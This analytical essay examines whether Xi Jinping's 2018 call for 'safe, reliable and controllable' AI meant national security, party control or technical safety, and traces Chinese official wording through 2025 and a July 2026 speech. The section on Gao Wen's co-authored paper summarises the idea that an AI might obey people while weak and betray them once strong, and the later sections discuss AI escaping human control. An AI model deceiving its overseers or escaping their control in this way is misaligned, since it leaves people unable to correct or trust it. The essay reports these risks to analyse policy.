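The national-security reading has some support, since Xi includes national security among the things to protect. But he names it second, after the people's interests, which almost anything could harm, from a wrong medical diagnosis to the loss of a job. The end of the sentence describes qualities of the technology. "Reliable" in particular is an engineering term that would add little if the sentence were about party rule.

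Just before the sentence on risk, Xi recommends AI as a tool for public security, smart cities and environmental work. The mention of public security could support the political reading, but he may simply have meant that officials who use AI for these purposes should make sure it works properly. Just after the sentence, he asks for laws, institutions and moral principles to ensure AI's "healthy development", and doesn't mention stability or enemies. That fits the technical reading, or at least a broad concern with the harm AI might do. None of this is strong evidence, because Xinhua's editors arranged the paraphrase.

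### How officials and advisers used the words at the time

Better evidence comes from what Chinese officials and their advisers meant by AI *anquan* in 2018. That September the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, published an *Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper*, which Allen's CNAS report cited for its warning about arms races. DigiChina translated parts of it the following February. The white paper applied the word to dangers including hacked networks, biased training data, unexplainable algorithms, mass unemployment and physical injury. It defined national security risks as risks to the military and the political system, and listed public opinion among the fields where AI could cause them. If Xi's drafters used "national security" in the same sense, the term already included the party's rule, and the national-security and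 political readings are hard to separate.

The researchers also counted the use of AI *for* security, including censorship, policing and the monitoring of public opinion, as part of AI security. Their framework covers risks, security applications, and management through laws, standards and technical methods. Xi covers much the same subjects in the readout, moving from AI in public security to risk and then to law and ethics. There is no evidence that his drafters had read the white paper. But an official who thought about AI security this way would have found that order natural, and in that case the mention of public security would be little evidence of which risks Xi had in mind.

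In early 2019, American specialists split over the white paper in DigiChina's *Online Symposium*, much as others later split over Xi's phrase. Kania saw an ideological side to CAICT's framework and expected the government to treat even unemployment caused by AI as a threat to the regime. Rui Zhong of the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, thought regulators wanted to curb anything that might interrupt the work of the government or the party. Justin Sherman, a fellow at New America, pointed out that people in democracies also worried about defective algorithms and biased data, and thought both sides might gain from common standards. The white paper covers both kinds of problem, so all of them had evidence for their views.

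The best contemporary evidence for the technical reading comes from Tan's lecture to the legislature five days before the session. Tan used the three adjectives twice, both times about the development of AI in general. Immediately after the second use, he praised foreign efforts, including OpenAI's founding aim of building friendly AI and the 23 Asilomar principles, a set of guidelines for AI research that many scientists had signed. He also listed "loss of control over security" first among the social problems AI might cause, before problems of law, morality and privacy. So a senior scientist could use almost the same phrase as Xi while thinking about the safety of the technology, but Xi's drafters may have taken the words from somewhere else.

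Xi returned to AI in January 2019, in a speech to officials from across the country on preventing "major risks". According to The Diplomat (2019), he listed seven areas of risk, starting with politics and ideology, and told the officials to "ensure social stability". In China Daily's *Readiness to manage risks called key task*, his remarks on AI come under science and technology, whose security he called an important part of national security. The speech favours the national-security and political readings, and it is useful evidence because Xi gave it himself within three months of the session. But it also gives some support to the safety reading, because he asked for faster legislation on AI together with gene editing, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, drones and service robots, all of which can injure people even when no foreign enemy or dissident is involved.

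The sentence on risk was most likely meant broadly. In 2018 a Chinese official could use these words to cover faulty algorithms, foreign attacks and political unrest all at once, and the drafters had no obvious reason to single out one of them.

### Sheehan and Concordia AI

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) made the clearest case for the national-security reading. Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He wrote that senior leaders had for years used the phrase about AI being safe (or secure), reliable and controllable, but that the context suggested a focus on "national security and sovereign control over AI" rather than technical safety. He didn't say which parts of the context he meant, or discuss the 2018 sentence separately.

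Sheehan thinks the leaders' concerns later shifted towards safety. In September 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry called for AI to remain "always under human control", and Xi included the idea in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI safety. This appears in a section on national security, close to passages on food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief. Sheehan inferred from this that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. He was confident that they didn't mean politically sensitive content, which they dealt with in another section. An official explainer mentioned jobs and privacy but no extreme risks, while an article in the *People's Daily* called for research on the safety of large models.

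This makes Sheehan's account of the earlier period harder to defend. If a concern for public safety can appear under the heading of national security in 2024, the 2018 reference to national security could also have included one. The difference is in the surrounding subjects, which were disasters and medicines in 2024 but smart cities and government services in 2018. Sheehan may well be right about what mattered most to the leaders in 2018, but the readout doesn't justify excluding technical safety.

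CAICT's researchers allowed for the AI safety reading. They quoted the whole risk sentence at the start of the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written with a research arm of the retailer JD, and went on to discuss how to make AI stable, explainable and fair. Chinese policy papers often open with a quotation from Xi, whether or not it fits closely, so the quotation is weak evidence of what he meant. But it does show that a government think tank was applying the sentence to technical problems by July 2021, two years before Xi's governance initiative.

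Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI made a more limited claim in DigiChina's 2025 forum. They cited the 2018 session to show that Chinese leaders had mentioned AI safety before, because they thought Xi's second session on AI "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy. They didn't say which dangers the leaders had in mind in 2018, and they called it plausible but unconfirmed that even the 2025 session had covered risks from the most advanced systems. Their claim is compatible with most of what Sheehan wrote, since a leader can mention AI safety while worrying mainly about national security. But Wagner and Zhou translated *anquan* as "safe", which makes their claim look stronger in English than it would in Chinese.

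### Colville's case for political control

In July 2025, Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, disputed the belief that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. He named Sheehan among those who held it. His main evidence was a set of standards released that March by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The standards list 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A body involved in drafting the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity.

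Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek chatbots named no programmes and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, but added official initiatives and a reminder about national unity. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese pledge on AI safety in December 2024 also helped with the standards, so Colville concluded that the pledge probably used "safety" in the party's sense too.

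This is good evidence about Chinese regulation in 2025, and Colville acknowledged that some of the 31 risks match international ones. It has little bearing on the 2018 session, because the regulator released the standards more than six years later. According to Sheehan, even China's first AI regulations, which covered recommendation algorithms and deepfakes and also aimed to stop politically sensitive content, came only in the year after September 2021. Colville didn't claim that the standards explained the 2018 session. CAICT's 2018 white paper, which refers to the political system and public opinion, is better evidence for a political reading of the risk sentence.

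### Gao Wen's paper on general AI

Supporters of the technical reading have a similar problem with Gao Wen, who lectured at the session. He was the last of seven co-authors on a paper about the risks of artificial general intelligence (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* traces the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and the uncontrollability of a machine with a will of its own. According to the paper, such a machine could redesign itself repeatedly until it was far beyond human understanding, and if that led to an "intelligence explosion", the default outcome would be certain disaster. Much of the argument comes from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including the idea that an AI might obey people while it is weak and betray them once it is strong.

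Two of the Chinese terms in the paper, for "unreliable" and "uncontrollable", are the negatives of adjectives in Xi's sentence. The paper plainly uses "controllable" in its technical sense, and Gao, who lectured at the 2018 session, was a co-author. But the paper appeared almost three years after the session. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the work through a project numbered 2019, which suggests that the work began after the session. Liu and colleagues also complained that Chinese researchers and companies rarely paid attention to the safety of general AI. If that was still true in 2021, party officials are unlikely to have built a 2018 Politburo session around the subject. According to Sheehan, Gao called general AI a distant possibility at a Shanghai conference in July 2024.

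*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Someone could therefore have raised it with the leaders in 2018, but it is unknown whether Gao did.

### What changed in April 2025

At the second Politburo session on AI, Xi said the technology brought "unprecedented risks and challenges", according to CSET's translation of the readout. He asked for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and then repeated the three qualities from 2018. The 2025 readout doesn't mention national security, which the 2018 sentence had listed as something to protect. The remarks on risk are also in their own paragraph, apart from any mention of policing. This fits the shift that Sheehan described, though the drafters may only have been saving space.

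Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told DigiChina's forum that this was Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He expected new regulation soon. Helen Toner was struck by how little had changed since earlier party statements, despite the changes in the technology. She thought the choice of lecturer also showed continuity, because Zheng Nanning was an older kind of specialist who worked on computer vision and pattern recognition.

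ChinaTalk's anonymous essayist drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Zheng's selection. Zheng had warned that technology could cause disasters for humanity, and Gao had co-written the paper on general AI. The essayist therefore found it hopeful that both men who had briefed the Politburo on AI were "vocal on potential risks". The argument is reasonable for Zheng, but Gao's paper didn't exist when the party chose him. The party's reasons for choosing either man are unknown, and both had the seniority and government experience that such a lecture requires.

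Singer also saw the influence of international safety scientists in Xi's description of AI as a "global public good", a phrase from a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists had issued in Venice in 2024. The ChinaTalk essayist was more doubtful, noting that Xi had said "international", which Xinhua mistranslated as "global", and that he was talking about sharing the benefits of AI, whereas the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good.

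The request for monitoring and emergency response is better evidence, because it is specific. But Wagner and Zhou found similar measures in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in the national emergency plan of February 2025, and CAICT's white paper of September 2018 had already called for "risk monitoring and early warning, situational awareness, and emergency response" for a list of dangers that included threats to the political system. Xi's own request for such measures was new in 2025, but his words don't show whether he wanted to monitor runaway machines, online opinion or both.

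Johanna Costigan thought Chinese policymakers tacitly favoured general AI, and she rejected the assumption that fear of losing control would stop them from building it. If she is right, concern about control, in 2018 or later, doesn't imply reluctance to build powerful systems. Singer and colleagues studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. They found that it mainly represented China abroad and showed few signs of testing models at home. They thought the party might support it more to gain a place in global discussions than out of deep concern about safety.

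### Xi's speech in Shanghai, July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that Xinhua published in full. In the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he says AI must stay "always under human control" and calls for measures to "forestall loss of control". The wording on risk in his three main statements compares as follows.

| | October 2018 (readout) | April 2025 (readout) | July 2026 (full speech) |
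|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of risk | "Potential" | "Unprecedented" | "Inherent and secondary" |
| National security | Something to protect | Not mentioned | A concept that countries shouldn't overstretch |
| Measures | Analysis, prevention, laws, ethics | Laws, ethics, monitoring, early warning, emergency response | Much the same as in 2025 |
| Control | AI should be "controllable" | The same | The same, plus "human control" and "loss of control" |

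Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, told another DigiChina forum that "control" in Chinese AI policy could refer to politics, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She called the explicit reference to loss of control Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. She took a similar warning he gave in January to be about future technologies in general. A press report reposted in Telecomlive's *Move fast, but obey the rules* presented the January warning as being about AI, so the first mention may have come six months earlier.

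MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that campaigns against the development of superhuman AI, lists the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. This is the natural reading of Xi's words, but Arcesati doubted that he shared foreign researchers' worries about AI systems with the wrong goals. An essay in the party's main theoretical journal the day before had used "human control" more broadly, to include keeping human judgement and power in an age of AI. She thought the word "inherent", used of the risks, might hint that Xi was worried about flaws in the design of models.

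The 2026 speech makes it a little less likely that Xi was thinking about AI escaping human control in 2018. It shows that he could state that danger plainly when he wanted to, and Tan's lecture shows that Chinese officials were already hearing about it in the week of the 2018 session. But the 2018 text is a summary for a domestic audience, and Xinhua's editors could have cut such a remark from it. The 2026 text is a complete speech to foreign guests, and Xi had diplomatic reasons to mention the danger to them.

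The difference may also reflect changes in the technology more than any change in Xi's general attitude. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, argued in the same forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while China's own models lagged behind, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier. China had no model of that kind in October 2018.
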